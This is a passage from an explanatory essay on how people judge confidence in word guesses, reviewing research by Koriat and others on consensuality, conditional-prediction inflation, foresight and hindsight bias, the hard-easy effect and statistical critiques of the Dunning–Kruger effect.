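The model also predicts that confidence in the popular answer will rise with the size of its majority, while confidence in the unpopular answer will hardly change. Koriat found both patterns when he reanalysed the 1976 ratings. The popular answer received a higher average rating for 71 of the 85 pairs, although the typical difference was small (2.53 compared with 2.31 on the four-point scale).

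These comparisons involve different people, so the popular answers might have come from people who are generally more confident. An unpublished experiment from 1981 avoids this problem. Three women matched 84 of the same pairs 20 times, on successive days if possible, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. On average, each woman was more confident when she gave her usual answer to a pair than when she gave the other one. The averages were 59.6% and 57.7% for the first woman, 80.2% and 76.6% for the second, and 78.4% and 72.8% for the third. Three people is a very small sample, but each gave 1,680 answers, and the difference was statistically reliable for all three.

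Students in the general-knowledge experiment also answered the same questions a second time. Their first-round confidence averaged 72.5% for answers they later repeated and 56.4% for those they changed. Some of the changed answers were probably pure guesses, but even among answers with more than 60% confidence, students had been surer of those they later repeated.

Koriat concludes that people intend their confidence to express the chance that they are right, but that it actually reflects how likely they would be to choose the same answer again, a view he still defended in a 2024 article. This is one explanation for overconfidence, because someone can give the same wrong answer every time. On 36 of the general-knowledge questions, confidence was 12 points higher than accuracy but 13 points lower than the share of answers that students repeated. The 12-point gap isn't an estimate of ordinary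 overconfidence, because the list contained so many misleading questions. The 13-point gap may be too large because students could remember their earlier answers.

### Answers that come quickly

A simpler explanation is that people trust answers that come to mind easily. Koriat describes an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay (1993) in which people encountered some of the answers before a general-knowledge test. They recalled those answers faster and were more confident in them. In another experiment, people chose an answer and then listed either one reason for it or four. Those who listed four were less confident even though they had given more support for their answer, presumably because four reasons are harder to think of than one.

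Speed misleads people on the same questions as consistency does. In the general-knowledge experiment, students gave right answers faster than wrong ones when the popular answer was right, and more slowly when it was wrong. In both cases they were more confident in their faster answers, so they seem to have followed the same rule.

Speed might simply be a by-product of agreement among the considerations people weigh. Koriat simulated a version of his model in which people stop as soon as three considerations in a row favour the same option. They stop quickly when nearly all the considerations favour one option, so they give popular answers both faster and with more confidence.

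But speed and consistency weren't closely linked in the data. Answers that students later repeated had taken 4.27 seconds the first time, compared with 4.53 seconds for those they changed, and this difference could have been due to chance. We would expect a larger gap if speed were a good measure of how far people's thoughts agreed.

Kelley and Lindsay's experiment is better evidence that ease of recall itself affects confidence, because they made some answers easier to recall by showing them to people beforehand. But seeing an answer first might also make it feel more familiar, and people could take that familiarity as another reason to think the answer is right.

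### How much comes to mind

People are often sure that they know a word they can't recall. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argues that this feeling depends on how much partial information comes to mind and how easily. Someone who can't name the small country between France and Spain might think of mountains, skiing and a word starting with "A". These clues would make them feel that they know the name, and the feeling would be much the same if half of the clues were wrong. The feeling is usually justified because most of what people remember is correct.

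This account was meant for words that people fail to recall, but it can be tested on confidence in actual guesses. If the amount of information matters, some items should make people confident whichever answer they choose. If only consistency matters, confidence in the popular answer should rise and confidence in the unpopular one should fall slightly as the considerations available for an item become more one-sided.

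The results better support the idea that confidence is based on the amount of information. Some pairs made people feel surer than others, whichever answer they gave. Across the 85 foreign-word pairs, the correlation between average confidence in the popular answer and average confidence in the unpopular one was 0.60. For each of the three women who matched the pairs 20 times, it was 0.46 or 0.47.

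Koriat therefore added the amount of information to his model as a second influence, comparing it to the size of a sample. A poll is more convincing when its result is lopsided and when it includes more people. For the general-knowledge questions, he predicted average confidence in the popular answer from the share of students who chose it and average confidence in the unpopular answer. Together, these had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings. This shows that confidence in both answers to a question has a common source. He didn't measure the amount of information directly in this analysis, so the source could be something else.

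Confidence doesn't seem to be based on how quickly people answer. Students were more confident about questions on familiar subjects, but they took about as long to answer them (5.2 seconds) as questions on unfamiliar subjects (5.0 seconds).

Consistency best explains why people who give different answers to the same item differ in confidence. The amount of information may explain why people are more confident about some items than others. Ease also plays a part, but it is unclear how much it explains beyond the other two.

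### Simply knowing the answer

None of these accounts deals well with a single decisive fact. Most of the students thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, but one was completely sure it was Canberra because he had lived there. A model that weights every consideration equally cannot represent this kind of knowledge.

Such knowledge may explain why correctness still had some influence on confidence in the general-knowledge experiment. Koriat compared 13 questions that most students got right with 13 that most got wrong, matching them by the size of the majority. Students were 15.8 points more confident in the popular answer than in the unpopular one when the popular answer was right, but only 4.8 points more confident when it was wrong. In the foreign-word experiment, confident students moved towards the majority by about 10 points whether the majority was right or wrong, which makes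 sense because none of them knew the languages.

### Clues and word puzzles

In 1977, Koriat and his colleague Israel Lieblich gave people definitions and asked for the words, a task close to solving a crossword. According to Koriat, definitions differed consistently in how likely they were to lead people to the right word and in how likely they were to make people feel they knew it. These two properties were independent. A clue can therefore make solvers feel they know the answer even if it rarely leads anyone to it.

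A later experiment asked questions whose answers were names or words. On some questions, most people who gave an answer were right, and on others most were wrong. People who couldn't answer a question predicted how likely they were to recognise the answer later. The average correlation between their predictions and their success in recognising the answer was 0.31 for the first kind of question and −0.18 for the second.

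The accounts also lead to predictions about remote associates, puzzles in which the solver looks for one word that goes with three others. The solution to "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" is "cheese". If confidence comes from agreement, solvers should be much surer of a word that fits all three clues than of one that fits two. They should also be good at judging whether their answers are right, because the setter chose clues that agree on the right word. If ease also matters, a solution that comes to mind immediately should feel more certain than one that takes a minute to find, even when both fit all three clues. These predictions are inferred from experiments on other tasks rather than from studies of puzzle solvers.

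### How quickly people complete sentences

*The influence of cloze probability and item constraint on cloze task response time* (Staub, Grant and colleagues, 2015) reports that people in a timed cloze task gave popular completions faster than unpopular ones. They also answered faster when the sentence strongly favoured one word.

Staub and colleagues explain both results as a race. Reading the sentence activates several possible words, and the person gives whichever word reaches a certain level of activation first. Popular words are those that usually reach it quickly. A less popular word has to be unusually fast to beat a very popular one, but a slow word can win if no word is especially popular for that sentence.

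The words may not race independently. In a doctoral dissertation on a similar task, Ness found that the time people took to say the most popular completion depended on how popular the second most popular one was and how closely the two words were related, even though people didn't say the second word. The time someone takes to write "hive" may therefore partly reflect competition from "swarm".

These experiments measured speed, not confidence. But if people use speed to judge their guesses, they should feel surer of popular completions, as the consensuality principle also predicts.

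Unpopular completions would distinguish the accounts better. Suppose 5% of people complete a sentence with one word while 90% choose another. In a second sentence, 5% also choose a certain word, but it has no strong rival. The race account implies that the 5% will answer faster in the first sentence, so if confidence follows speed, they should also feel surer. In the basic version of Koriat's model, a larger majority for the other answer should either not change their confidence or lower it slightly. A researcher could test this by adding a confidence rating to a timed cloze task.

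### When the author wrote a less popular word

In the sentence about bees, 43% of people wrote "hive" and 19% "swarm". If the novelist wrote "swarm", the accounts predict the following:

| Basis of confidence | "Hive" compared with "swarm" | Confidence in the sentence as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among considerations | Higher for "hive" | Moderate, because several words fit |
| Speed | Higher for "hive", which should come faster | Lower than for a sentence with one clear favourite |
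| Amount of information | Little difference | High, because bees bring a lot to mind |

All of these predictions are inferences. The first two accounts imply that people will be more confident in the wrong word than in the right one. Suppose 100 people complete the sentence, and the 43 who write "hive" are 60% confident on average, while everyone else is 45% confident. If the novelist wrote "hive", average confidence is 60% for the right guesses and 45% for the wrong ones. If the novelist wrote "swarm", it is 45% for the right guesses and 53% for the wrong ones. People's thoughts and ratings are the same in both cases, but their self-knowledge looks good in the first and poor in the second.

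Koriat's model covers only choices between two options, where every consideration against "blunt" supports "sharp". Free guesses could differ because, in the sentence about bees, the considerations against "hive" are divided among "swarm", "bee", "nest" and other words. Someone might feel sure of "hive" because no single rival seems as good, even though more than half of people would write something else. If so, having many possible words could make people overconfident even when each alternative is weak.

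Confidence should still be a helpful guide in most texts, because a popular guess is usually more likely to be the author's word. The exceptions would be tests in which many of the author's words were surprising. Confidence might also be more accurate if the question were how many other people would write the same word, since that is closer to what it seems to reflect.

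## Why does a word seem easy to guess once it has been seen?

People greatly overestimate how many others would come up with a word when that word is already in front of them. In one experiment, they thought 64% of people would give a certain answer when only 2% did. This makes it hard for people to judge their own guesses after seeing the solution, because they can no longer see the gap as it looked before. A player who wrote "hive" and then learns that the novelist wrote "swarm" may feel that "swarm" was obvious.

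### Estimating how many people would say a given word

In a word-association test, people see or hear a word (the cue) and say the first word that comes to mind. Researchers have published tables of how many people give each answer, so they can check other people's estimates against these figures. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) showed people a cue with one possible answer (the target) and asked what percentage of people would give that answer to the cue. They called this estimate a conditional prediction.

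In the first of seven experiments, 30 students judged 45 pairs of Hebrew words:

| Pairs | Actual share giving the target | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0% | 8.4% |
| Weakly associated | 4.4% | 62.1% |
| Strongly associated | 23.9% | 78.3% |
| All | 9.4% | 49.6% |

Every student's average estimate was too high, and so was the average estimate for every pair. But the students noticed differences between pairs. The correlation between estimated and actual percentages, calculated for each student across the pairs, averaged 0.64. Some of this correlation probably arose because related and unrelated words are easy to tell apart.

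The unrelated pairs might have made the others look more strongly connected than they were, so the second experiment left them out. The estimates still averaged 64%, when the true figure was 14%. Another group estimated how many people would say some other word instead. Their answers averaged 44%, compared with a true figure of 86%, so people greatly underestimated the alternatives even when asked about them directly.

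The estimates can also add up to more than 100%, even though each person in an association test gives only one answer. In the Hebrew tables, 49% of people answer "chimney" with "smoke" and 15% with "house". For 20 such cues, Koriat and colleagues had one group estimate how common the top answer was and another group do the same for the second most common answer. The estimates averaged 73.5% and 69.4%, a total of about 143%. The true total was 39.5%, because each cue had an average of about 24 other answers.

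Different people judged the two answers in that experiment, so nobody had contradicted themselves. But when 20 other students judged both answers, their estimates still added up to 129%. Only four students gave estimates that totaled less than 100%.

### Why the target seems to fit

Koriat and colleagues think that the target changes how people interpret the cue. On its own, "cheese" might suggest mice, crackers or milk. Next to "cheddar", it suggests kinds of cheese, and "cheddar" then seems a natural answer. They call this backward activation, because the influence runs from the target back to the cue.

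An experiment tested the idea with 60 Hebrew word pairs that are strongly associated in only one direction. In American word-association tables, for example, 92% of people answer "cheddar" with "cheese", but only 5% answer "cheese" with "cheddar". When the Hebrew pairs were in the forward order (like "cheddar–cheese"), 60% of people gave the target, and the estimates averaged 81%. In the backward order (like "cheese–cheddar"), 2% gave it, and the estimates averaged 64%.

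Random error could explain some of this, since an estimate of something close to 0% can be far too high but not far too low. But the estimates for unrelated pairs averaged only 8%, so random error alone doesn't seem to be enough. People might also have answered the question in reverse, estimating how many would say "cheese" after "cheddar". That would explain the high estimates in the backward order, but in the forward order it would have produced estimates close to 2%.

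People may simply have judged how closely the two words were related and turned that feeling into a percentage, and this explanation is harder to rule out. "Cheese" and "cheddar" are equally related in either order. Koriat and colleagues themselves remark that conditional predictions behave rather like similarity ratings. On either explanation, people neglect the other answers the cue would have brought to mind.

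Giving their own answer first didn't make people's estimates much more accurate. In one condition, they saw only the cue and said the first word they thought of before seeing the target. For pairs in the backward order, such as "cheese" followed by "cheddar", their own word differed from the target 95% of the time, yet they still estimated that 47% of people would give the target.

The same experiment suggests that people also overestimate how many others share their answers. When a participant's word matched the target, the estimates averaged 85% in the forward order, compared with a true figure of 62%. In the backward order, they averaged 75%, compared with a true figure of 4%, though such matches were rare. Asking players how many people would write the same word as they did may therefore not correct their overconfidence. However, these participants might have given lower estimates if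 their word hadn't then appeared on the screen as the target.

### Ratings that start near 50

In *Judgments of associative memory*, Maki (2007) had people rate pairs of cues and answers and compared the ratings with the true percentage of people who gave each answer. The ratings rose in a straight line as the answers became more common, but the line started at about 50 on a 100-point scale, and each 10-point increase in the true percentage raised the rating by less than 5 points.

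To see what this does to a rare answer, suppose that the line is

rating = 50 + 0.4 × true percentage

and that it also applies to completions of the sentence about bees. This is only an illustration, because Maki used single words as cues.

| Completion | Share of people who give it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Hive" | 43% | 67 |
| "Swarm" | 19% | 58 |
| "Bee" | 9% | 54 |
| "Nest" | 8% | 53 |
| A word that one person in 100 gives | 1% | 50 |

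The rare word's rating is 50 times the correct value, while the rating for "hive" is about one and a half times the correct value. People give "hive" 43 times as often as the rare word, but the ratings differ by only 17 points. On this line, a rating is accurate only for a word that 83% of people give, and it is too low for words that more people give.

The line can't extend to words with no connection to the cue, because people give unrelated pairs very low ratings. A weak connection seems enough to raise a rating from near zero to about 50.

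A researcher could correct the ratings by subtracting 50 and dividing by 0.4, which would turn a rating of 58 back into 20%. But real ratings don't fall exactly on the line, and dividing by 0.4 makes their errors two and a half times as large. A rating that is 10 points too high gives a corrected estimate that is 25 points too high. The shallow slope is therefore a more serious fault than the high starting point, which can be corrected without enlarging the errors.

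Maki attributes the two faults to different causes. The shallow slope seems to come from a basic inability to tell strong associations from weaker ones, and the high starting point partly from a separate tendency to overestimate. *Alleviating inflation of conditional predictions* (Koriat, 2008) describes evidence from Maki's experiments that fits this view. People didn't become more sensitive to the differences between pairs when they got feedback on their errors, or when they rated several answers to the same cue and the ratings had to total 100.

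### Predicting one's own memory

Students make a similar mistake when they predict what they will remember. In *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, Koriat and Bjork (2005) had 20 students study 48 pairs of words for five seconds each. Right after each pair, the students estimated how likely they were to recall the second word when shown the first. They took the test after seeing the whole list.

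| Pairs | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Forward order, such as "kittens–cats" | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| Backward order, such as "cats–kittens" | 75.7% | 60.3% |
| Unrelated | 37.3% | 24.3% |

The order of the words had little effect on the predictions but a large effect on recall. While studying "cats–kittens", a student can see how well the words go together. On the test, "cats" appears alone and may bring "dogs" to mind instead. Koriat and Bjork call the resulting overconfidence foresight bias.

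The forward pairs show that seeing the answer doesn't always make people overconfident. The predictions were wrong when the two words, seen together, seemed more closely connected than the cue alone would suggest. In another experiment, students were also overconfident about pairs such as "bed" and "night", which look related although the association tables listed neither word as an answer to the other.

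For backward pairs, foresight bias was 15 points, while conditional predictions were inflated by 62. The gap is partly because the students had studied the pairs and could remember them, unlike people taking an association test. Only 2% of people would normally answer such a cue with the target, but the students recalled it 60% of the time, so a high estimate was much closer to the truth for recall.

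Koriat and Bjork also describe earlier experiments by Nelson and Dunlosky, in which people judged their memory far more accurately if they waited a while and then saw only the cue. Waiting didn't have this benefit if the answer was shown again. A student who wants to know whether they have learned a word should therefore cover the answer and try to recall it before judging.

### Remembering what one thought before

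Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember one's earlier judgement as closer to the truth than it was. Suppose a player gives "swarm" a 20% chance, learns that it was the right word and later remembers having given it 35%. The player is wrong about their own past judgement, whereas a conditional prediction is about what other people would say. Koriat and Bjork write that both hindsight and foresight bias seem to reflect a failure to escape the influence of the correct answer, and they speculate that a similar mechanism underlies both. They point out that hindsight bias distorts a memory, while foresight bias distorts a judgement of one's own knowledge.

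The evidence on hindsight in word tasks is mostly indirect. In a 1997 experiment that Koriat and Bjork cite, Dunlosky and Nelson found that people predicted better recall when they saw a whole word pair than when they saw only the cue. They suggested that seeing the pair made people feel they had known the answer all along. But the participants didn't have to remember an earlier judgement, so the experiment doesn't prove that their memories changed.

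In a 1996 experiment by Kelley and Jacoby, people estimated how hard other people would find certain anagrams. Their estimates were quite accurate when they had solved the anagram themselves, but much less accurate when the solution was in view. Seeing the solution may have made hard anagrams look easy. It may also have deprived people of the evidence they would have gained by struggling with a hard anagram. A player who has already tried to fill a gap has this evidence when the solution appears, but the experiment with "cheese" and "cheddar" suggests that people don't make full use of it.

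A cloze test could measure hindsight bias directly. Before seeing any solutions, players would rate several candidate words for each gap. The researcher would then reveal the solutions to half the gaps and later ask the players to recall all their ratings. Memories of ratings drift anyway, so the researcher needs the gaps without solutions for comparison. Players would show hindsight bias if they remembered rating the correct words higher than they had, but only for the gaps whose solutions they had seen.

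Without such a record, a player's claim that they "nearly wrote" the right word is hard to interpret. Hindsight could make players judge themselves too kindly, because they believe they almost had the answer, or too harshly, because they think they should have seen it. The experiments on conditional predictions don't show which is more common, since they measured only how likely the target seemed.

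### Clues that seem clear to the person giving them

Someone who gives clues in a game knows the answer from the start, which can make it hard to imagine the view of a person who knows less. Psychologists call this difficulty the "curse of knowledge". Koriat and Bjork describe an experiment from Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation, in which people tapped out the rhythm of a familiar song and estimated the chance that a listener would recognise it. The tappers predicted 50% on average, but listeners recognised less than 3% of the songs. The tappers presumably had in mind a melody that the listeners could not hear.

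Ordinary speech gives listeners much more information than tapping does, but Keysar and Henly (2002) found that speakers still overestimated how well their listeners would understand what they meant.

The word pairs suggest how a clue-giver could go wrong. A player who wants a partner to say "cheddar" might offer the clue "cheese", because the two words obviously go together, but very few people would think of "cheddar" first. "Cheddar" is a far better clue for "cheese", although the words are just as closely related. Considering what else a clue might bring to mind is therefore more useful than considering how well it fits the answer. A poor clue is somewhat more likely to work in a real game than in an association test, because the partner tries to work out what the clue-giver has in mind and can often guess again.

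### Why reading researchers still use such ratings

Researchers who study reading often need to know how predictable each word in a text is. They usually measure this by cloze probability, but a word that one reader in 1,000 would supply probably won't turn up in a test with 80 participants. Some therefore show people the word and ask how much they would have expected it.

In *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences*, de Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023) compared three measures of how predictable a word is. One group of people guessed each word from the part of the sentence before it. For example, they saw "The bored looking" and guessed the next word. Other people saw the same fragment with the actual next word, "soldier", and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would expect it to follow. The instructions stressed that they were not rating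 whether the word was plausible or sensible. The researchers also calculated each word's probability with several language models.

They then tested how well each measure predicted existing recordings of people reading the same sentences. The ratings were the best predictor of reading times when readers pressed a key to reveal each word. They were also the best predictor of the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is weaker for predictable words.

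In the eye-movement data, GPT-2 small predicted most measures of how long people looked at a word better than the ratings did. But when de Varda and colleagues allowed for the effects of the preceding words on reading speed, the ratings did slightly better.

These results are compatible with heavily inflated ratings, because predicting reading times requires only that more predictable words get higher ratings. On the line assumed earlier, a word with a true percentage of 2% gets a rating of about 51, and a word with 60% gets 74. These ratings are too high, but they correlate perfectly with the true percentages. When a researcher uses them to predict reading times, fitting a new line to the data adjusts for the high starting point and shallow slope.

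Averaging also helps, because about 60 people rated each word and much of the random error in their ratings cancelled out. One person's rating of a word would be a much poorer guide.

De Varda and colleagues didn't test whether the ratings were inflated, and their 1-to-5 scale couldn't have shown it because its points weren't defined as percentages. The process that inflates conditional predictions may even make the ratings a better measure of reading difficulty. Like the raters, a reader who reaches "soldier" sees the word, and noticing how well it fits the sentence may make it easier to read. If so, the ratings could measure reading difficulty well even if they don't accurately reflect how many people would have guessed the word.

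### What reduces the inflation

Koriat tried three remedies in 2008, using the lopsided pairs from the earlier experiments. The table gives the average estimates for pairs in the backward order, where the true figure was 2%. It also includes the earlier attempts to make people think of other answers.

| What people did | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Judged the pairs alone | 64% |
| Said one word of their own before seeing the target | 47% |
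| Said two words of their own before seeing the target | 44% |
| Gave two other answers with the target in view | 56% |
| Judged the pairs alone, with payment for accuracy | 65% |
| Practised listing other answers between two rounds of estimates | 55% before, about 38% after |
| Agreed on each estimate with a partner | 30% |

In the payment experiment, 24 students earned about 25 cents for each estimate within 5 percentage points of the true value. Only 3% of their estimates for backward pairs were that close. Several students said afterwards that they had thought of other possible answers, so a lack of effort doesn't fully explain the errors. Most said they found it hard to ignore the target when the words were related.

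The practice in listing alternatives was more demanding. For each of ten cues, students wrote six answers, estimated how common each was and judged a target. Even then, their estimates for the six answers added up to 137% on average. Students who did this between two rounds of judging the same pairs lowered their estimates by about 13 points overall. This removed the bias for forward pairs, but estimates for backward pairs were still about 19 times too high.

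Students who practised before their only round of estimates did not do reliably better than those who hadn't practised yet. Nearly all of them said they couldn't see how the exercise was meant to help. Koriat suggests that people may need to try estimating first to benefit from the practice. No group judged the pairs twice without practising, so repetition could explain some of the improvement in the group that made estimates both before and after practising.

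Working with a partner helped most. Two students sat together, discussed each pair of words and had to agree on an estimate. Their estimates were lower than those of people working alone for every type of word pair, although an estimate of 30% is still 15 times the true figure.

Averaging two people's estimates can't explain this, because it wouldn't lower the overall mean. In a further experiment, students made their own estimates first and then agreed on joint ones with a partner. For backward pairs, the average fell from 58% to 45%, and the joint estimate was lower than the average of the two individual ones in 73% of cases. The smaller improvement suggests that discussion helps more if it starts before either person has settled on a number. These students were also far too sure of their joint estimates. They expected to earn the bonus for 92% of them but earned it for only 32%.

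Koriat thinks that having to justify an estimate makes people reason about it and act on that reasoning. Recordings of ten pairs of students fit this explanation. The students listed their own associations, objected that 10% of people was a lot, and pointed out that "cradle" suggests "baby" more than "baby" suggests "cradle". One complained, "It is a problem that we see the target word."

The same 20 students then judged new words alone. Their estimates for backward pairs averaged 33%, almost the same as the 31% they had agreed on with their partners and much lower than the 58% from students who hadn't yet worked with anyone. The discussion had evidently changed how they approached the task, but they made these estimates straight afterward, so the change may not last.

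## Are poor guessers the most overconfident, and are hard words to blame?

On most tests, the people with the lowest scores overrate themselves the most, and nearly everybody overrates themselves more when the questions are hard. Random error alone can produce both patterns, so they aren't enough to show that weak guessers lack self-knowledge or that hard words make people overconfident. Researchers have tried to work out how much of each pattern remains after accounting for random error.

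### Hard questions and easy questions

In the 1970s, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 50 psychology graduate students general-knowledge questions with two options each. They then compared the best and weakest students on the easy and hard questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the weakest students got 34% of the hard questions right but were 68% confident on average, while the best students got 69% right and were 71% confident. On the easy questions, even the weakest students were slightly underconfident (85% right and 82% confident), and the best students were substantially underconfident.

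Poor confidence ratings explain only part of the weakest students' 34-point gap. These students did worse than chance, so some of the hard questions probably misled them. Even if they had given every answer the lowest possible rating, 50%, they would have been overconfident by 16 points.

The students gave lower ratings to hard questions, but not low enough. The same was true across 16 experiments or parts of experiments with two-option questions. People were generally less confident on harder tests (the correlation between mean confidence and the percentage of right answers was 0.91), but mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%, while accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%.

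Mixing easy and hard questions in one test might have caused this, if people judged each question against the others. To check, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 48 people a test of 50 hard questions and 45 others a test of 50 easy ones. The calibration curves were essentially the same as before.

Expertise didn't improve calibration either once accuracy was equal. Psychology graduate students got 76% of both the psychology and the general-knowledge questions right, and they were no better calibrated on the psychology questions.

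These were all tests of general knowledge. The closest evidence from word guessing is Clarke's experiment, in which listeners were overconfident about unclear words and underconfident about clear ones.

Language models seem to adjust their confidence to difficulty even less than people do. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found this with Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The models became more sensitive to difficulty when the researchers asked for a confidence rating first and the answer separately.

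### How random error produces the same pattern

Suppose 100 people each fill 20 gaps, every guess has a 50% chance of being right, and everyone rates every guess at 50%. They are all perfectly calibrated. By luck alone, the top quarter will get about 64% right and the bottom quarter about 36%. The bottom quarter will therefore look overconfident by 14 points and the top quarter underconfident by the same amount.

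Sorting gaps by difficulty has the same effect. If people happen to do badly on a gap, the researcher classifies it as hard, and the same bad luck makes people look overconfident about it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, call this problem linear dependency. It arises because researchers use accuracy both to group the items and to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy.

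One remedy is to use half of the answers to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. A simpler one in cloze research is to classify gaps by how often an earlier group of people supplied the missing word, so that luck in the new experiment doesn't affect the classification.

Random error in choosing a rating will also make people look underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones, because ratings can't go beyond the ends of the scale. Someone who is certain of an answer can only err by rating it below 100%, while someone who has no idea which of two options is right can only err by rating their choice above 50%. Easy tests produce more of the first error and hard tests more of the second.

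On a cloze test, where ratings start at 0%, an error can easily turn a 2% chance into a rating of 10% or 20%. People get only about three in ten words right in ordinary prose, so such errors would make them look overconfident on average, even if they didn't tend to overrate their guesses.

*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) concludes from a mathematical analysis that all types of judges show the hard-easy effect under almost all conditions. If so, we would learn little about the effect's cause by finding it in a word-guessing experiment.

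### How much of the hard-easy effect remains

Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of the effect after correcting for these problems. They used 17 sets of results from their own laboratory, all on two-option general-knowledge questions. The table shows how much overconfidence changed for every 10-point rise in accuracy, and how much of the variation in overconfidence could be predicted from accuracy.

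| Correction | Change in overconfidence | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.3 points | 51% |
| For the ends of the scale | −4.1 points | 31% |
| For linear dependency | −4.2 points | 23% |
| For both | −2.0 points | 6% |

After both corrections, the predicted result is overconfidence of 3 points on a test where people got half the answers right, and underconfidence of 6 points on one where they got everything right. This effect is small and could be due to chance.

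But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to +0.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or nearly three quarters of the original one. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis used each of the 17 sets twice, swapping the two halves. The correction for the ends of the scale also assumes that people's underlying beliefs are well calibrated and that only their ratings contain error.

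How the questions were chosen had a clearer effect. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 sets of results from questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world, with 95 sets from questions chosen in other ways. Average confidence was 73% for both, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others. People were therefore overconfident by 1 percentage point on the random questions and 9 points on the others.

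Difficulty doesn't fully explain this difference. When Juslin and colleagues compared only question sets where about 65% of answers were right, people were still overconfident by 5 points on the random questions and 10 on the others. Test writers may favour questions with surprising answers, which mislead people who reason sensibly. Someone who makes a cloze test by picking interesting words from a novel could easily do the same.

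The corrections change the explanation of overconfidence, but they don't make individual ratings more accurate. If random error leads a player to rate a hopeless guess at 20%, that rating will still mislead a teammate who relies on it.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overrated themselves the most. They proposed that people need much the same skills to answer a question as to recognise a wrong answer. Poor performers would then carry a "dual burden" of making more mistakes and being less able to notice them.

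In one of their tests, which had 20 logic questions, the lowest-scoring quarter of students got 10 right on average, and the highest-scoring quarter got 17. Both groups estimated that they had got about 14 right, so the weakest students overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points, while the strongest underestimated theirs by about 15 (Fortune, 2023).

The same pattern appears if people know nothing about how well they did. Suppose four groups take a test, and everyone estimates a score of 60:

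| Actual score | Estimated score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 too high |
| 40 | 60 | 20 too high |
| 60 | 60 | None |
| 80 | 60 | 20 too low |

The lowest group makes the largest error, but its members have no less insight than anyone else. Every group estimated 60, and because the average score was only 50, that estimate was furthest from the lowest group's score.

Krueger and Mueller proposed this explanation in 2002 (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the original study). They argued that the pattern results from people's tendency to think they are better than average, combined with regression to the mean. Whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, regression to the mean occurs, so people with extreme scores on one, such as a test, tend to be closer to average on the other, such as their estimate of their own score.

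The weakest students seem even more overconfident when they estimate their rank rather than their score. In the same experiment, they thought on average that they had done better than 62% of the participants. The true average for the bottom quarter is only 12.5%, so, as PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* points out, they overestimated their rank by 49.5 points. Their error in estimating their scores was less than half as large.

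Two other critics, McIntosh and Della Sala, object that such studies "double-dip" by using the same test result both to sort people into groups and to calculate their errors. This is the linear dependency problem again. According to a reply in The Psychologist, researchers have found the effect in many groups, including medical residents, chess players and beginning pilots. These results suggest that the pattern is common, but any study that sorts and scores people with the same test still has this problem, even if many other studies agree with it.

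### How well people know their overall ability

Regression to the mean will be strong if people's estimates of their ability are only weakly related to their actual ability. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024) combined results from 36,833 people who had estimated their own intelligence and taken a standard test. The correlation between estimates and scores was 0.30 overall, 0.31 for verbal ability, 0.25 for spatial ability and 0.43 for numerical ability.

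Verbal self-estimates were therefore about as accurate as estimates of general intelligence. Freund and Kasten's earlier meta-analysis of 41 studies found a similar overall correlation of 0.33. It too found that people judged their numerical ability, but not their verbal ability, more accurately than their general intelligence.

These are correlations across people, so they don't measure how well anyone judges single guesses. Someone might misjudge how their vocabulary compares with other people's and still know that "hive" was a shaky guess.

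Even so, a correlation of 0.30 is low enough to produce a large Dunning–Kruger pattern. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose people's estimates of their own IQ have the same average and spread. On average, people with an IQ of 85 will estimate 95.5, which is 10.5 points too high, and people with an IQ of 115 will estimate 104.5, which is 10.5 points too low. If everyone also adds 10 points because they like to think well of themselves, the estimates will average 20.5 points too high for people with an IQ of 85 and only half a point too low for people with an IQ of 115.

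The example assumes the same weak relationship between ability and self-estimate at every level of ability, and it adds the same 10 points to everyone's self-estimate. Yet the resulting pattern looks just as it would if less able people didn't know their limits while more able people judged themselves well.

### Testing for a real difference

In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two tests that don't divide people into groups. The first checks whether self-estimates are more widely scattered among people with low scores. The second checks whether self-estimates follow ability less closely at the bottom of the range than at the top. The researchers found no good evidence of either pattern for general intelligence, and concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

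The first result was a correlation of only −0.05 between ability and the size of people's errors. Hiller (2023) argues in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that this may be due to how Gignac and Zajenkowski recoded the answers.

Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, applied both tests to verbal, numerical, spatial and general intelligence. The 281 participants, mostly university students, estimated their IQs before taking the intelligence tests. Dividing the participants into quarters produced the familiar pattern for every ability except numerical intelligence, but most of the evidence for it disappeared with the newer methods.

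Verbal ability was the partial exception, because people with lower verbal scores made somewhat larger errors in either direction, with a correlation of −0.17 between score and size of error. The second test gave only weak support, because the result wasn't robust when the researchers resampled the data. Hofer and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to admit weaknesses in verbal ability because they value it more than other abilities.

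This evidence is too weak to show that poor word guessers are especially bad at judging their own accuracy. The sample included few people with low ability, and the verbal test had only 20 questions and was less reliable than the others. It also measured verbal reasoning, which may have little to do with predicting the next word of a novel.

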